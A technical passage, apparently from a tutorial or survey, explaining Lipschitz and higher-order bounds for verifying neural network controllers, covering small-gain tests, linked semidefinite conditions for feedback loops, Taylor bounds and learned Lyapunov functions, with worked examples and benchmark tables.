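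A system that converges can still have a Lipschitz constant above 1 in a standard norm. For example, repeatedly applying the map from (x₁, x₂) to (0.5x₁ + x₂, 0.5x₂) shrinks every vector toward zero, but the map's L∞ constant is 1.5. If each step adds an L∞ error of at most 0.01, the L∞ bound on the accumulated error after 50 steps is about 13 million. The norm max(|x₁|, 4|x₂|) gives a much smaller bound. In this norm, the constant is 0.75 and each new error is at most 0.04, so the accumulated error never exceeds 0.04/(1 − 0.75) = 0.16. Since this norm is never smaller than the L∞ norm, the L∞ error is also at most 0.16.

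### Feedback loops

When a network controls a machine, its output changes the machine's state, which then becomes the network's next input. The small-gain test uses the largest factor by which each of them can amplify a change. The loop is stable if the product of the two factors is below 1.

This test can reject a loop that is clearly stable. Suppose the next state is 0.5x + u(x), where the controller u has a slope between −1 and 0. The slope of the whole step then lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so any two states move closer together. But the machine can amplify a lasting change in u by a factor of 2, and u may have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product is 2. The Lipschitz constant leaves out the sign of the slope, so the product doesn't reflect that the controller always pushes against the change.

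In their 2026 paper on feedback systems, Wang and colleagues keep some of this information. They split the semidefinite program for the whole loop into a condition on the machine and a condition on the network, linked by three matrices. The small-gain test is the special case where two of these matrices are multiples of the identity and the third is zero. Optimizing the matrices can give a tighter result. Fast Lipschitz methods handle most of the network, and the size of the remaining program doesn't depend on the network's depth.

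In one test, a standard linear controller and a tanh network with two hidden layers of 256 units together set the thrust of a spacecraft docking with another. Each thruster's strength could be off by 5%. The table gives upper bounds on the gain from thrust disturbances to the spacecraft's position and velocity. This gain acts as an L2 Lipschitz constant for the whole loop, because it relates whole sequences of disturbances to whole sequences of states.

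| Lipschitz method | Small-gain test | Linked conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EP-LipSDP | 1.79 | 1.23 |
| ECLipsE | 1.96 | 1.38 |
| ECLipsE-GC | 2.08 | 1.46 |

The full semidefinite program gave 1.15, so the linked conditions recovered most of the loss. In tests on artificial systems with 50 units per layer, the full program ran out of memory at 80 layers. At 5,000 layers, the linked conditions with ECLipsE-GC still gave a bound of 7.72 for a machine with five state variables, compared with 10.29 from the small-gain test.

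These conditions guarantee that any two runs of the loop converge to each other when there is no outside disturbance, but not that the runs settle at a fixed state. Wang and colleagues construct a time-varying loop whose runs converge to each other but never settle. If one run settles at a fixed state, all the others settle there too.

### Gradients, curvature and learned Lyapunov functions

Multiplying a Lipschitz constant by a distance treats the function as equally steep everywhere. For smooth networks, the gradient at the centre of a ball often gives a better bound. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, compare these two limits on how far the output can rise within an L2 distance r:

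- from the Lipschitz constant alone: L · r
- from the gradient and its own Lipschitz constant C: ‖gradient at the centre‖ · r + ½C · r²

If L = 5, the gradient has length 1 and C = 20, the second limit is smaller than the first for r below 0.4. At r = 0.1 the first limit is 0.5 and the second is 0.2, but at r = 1 they are 5 and 11. A third limit also uses the second derivatives at the centre and leaves a remainder proportional to r³, so it helps most on even smaller balls. The smallest of the three is always valid.

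These bounds also depend on the norm. For an L∞ box of half-width r in n dimensions, the L2 Lipschitz term becomes √n · L · r. The gradient term uses the L1 norm, the dual of L∞, so it needs no conversion to L2, but the remainder grows to ½C · n · r².

Entesari and Fazlyab used these limits to bound the states a simulated quadrotor could reach in ten steps under a tanh controller. Their program split the input region until the bounds were within a chosen tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.01, adding second derivatives cut the number of pieces from 908,000 to 120,000 and the time from 320 to 109 seconds. At 0.001, adding them cut the number of pieces to about a quarter, but each piece took longer to check, and the times were nearly equal (531 and 555 seconds).

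Similar bounds can prove that a controller is stable. A Lyapunov function is positive everywhere except at the desired state, where it is zero, and decreases as the system moves, like energy in a system with friction. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) train a controller and a Lyapunov function together, using layers with known Lipschitz constants. Their program then checks the required inequalities box by box. It evaluates each inequality at the centre of a box, subtracts the largest possible change within the box, and splits the box if the result is negative.

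In the worst case, halving the tolerance multiplies the number of boxes by 2^d if the program uses only a Lipschitz bound, but by 2^(d/2) if it also uses gradients and a curvature limit. For a unit cube with d = 4, slope and curvature limits of 1 and a tolerance of 0.001, the formulas give about 10¹³ and 10⁷ boxes, up to a constant factor. The measured times for checking that the Lyapunov function decreases show a similar advantage in higher dimensions:

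| System | State variables | Lipschitz bound only | Higher-order bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.17–0.19 s | 0.62–0.71 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | over 4 hours | 13–78 s |
| Robot arm | 8 | over 12 hours | 9.5 hours |

For the pendulum, the Lipschitz bound alone is faster because there are few boxes and each is quick to check. For the robot arm, even the higher-order bounds take most of a day on a graphics processor.

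The program also accepts an inequality once its upper and lower bounds differ by less than 10⁻⁶, even if the lower bound is slightly negative. For the cart, a quadrotor and the robot arm, the required rate of decrease is below 10⁻⁶ in some of the states checked, so a run that ended under this rule would not strictly prove that the function decreases there. Wei and colleagues don't report which rule ended each run, but a smaller tolerance would remove the doubt.

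The proof covers disturbances up to a stated size, so it can also cover errors in the model of the machine. If the rate of change the model predicts for each state differs from the real one by at most a known amount, Wei and colleagues treat the difference as a disturbance. The state then provably ends up near the desired point, but not necessarily at it. As with the covering argument, someone has to supply the limit on the model's error, and the stability guarantee is only as reliable as that limit.
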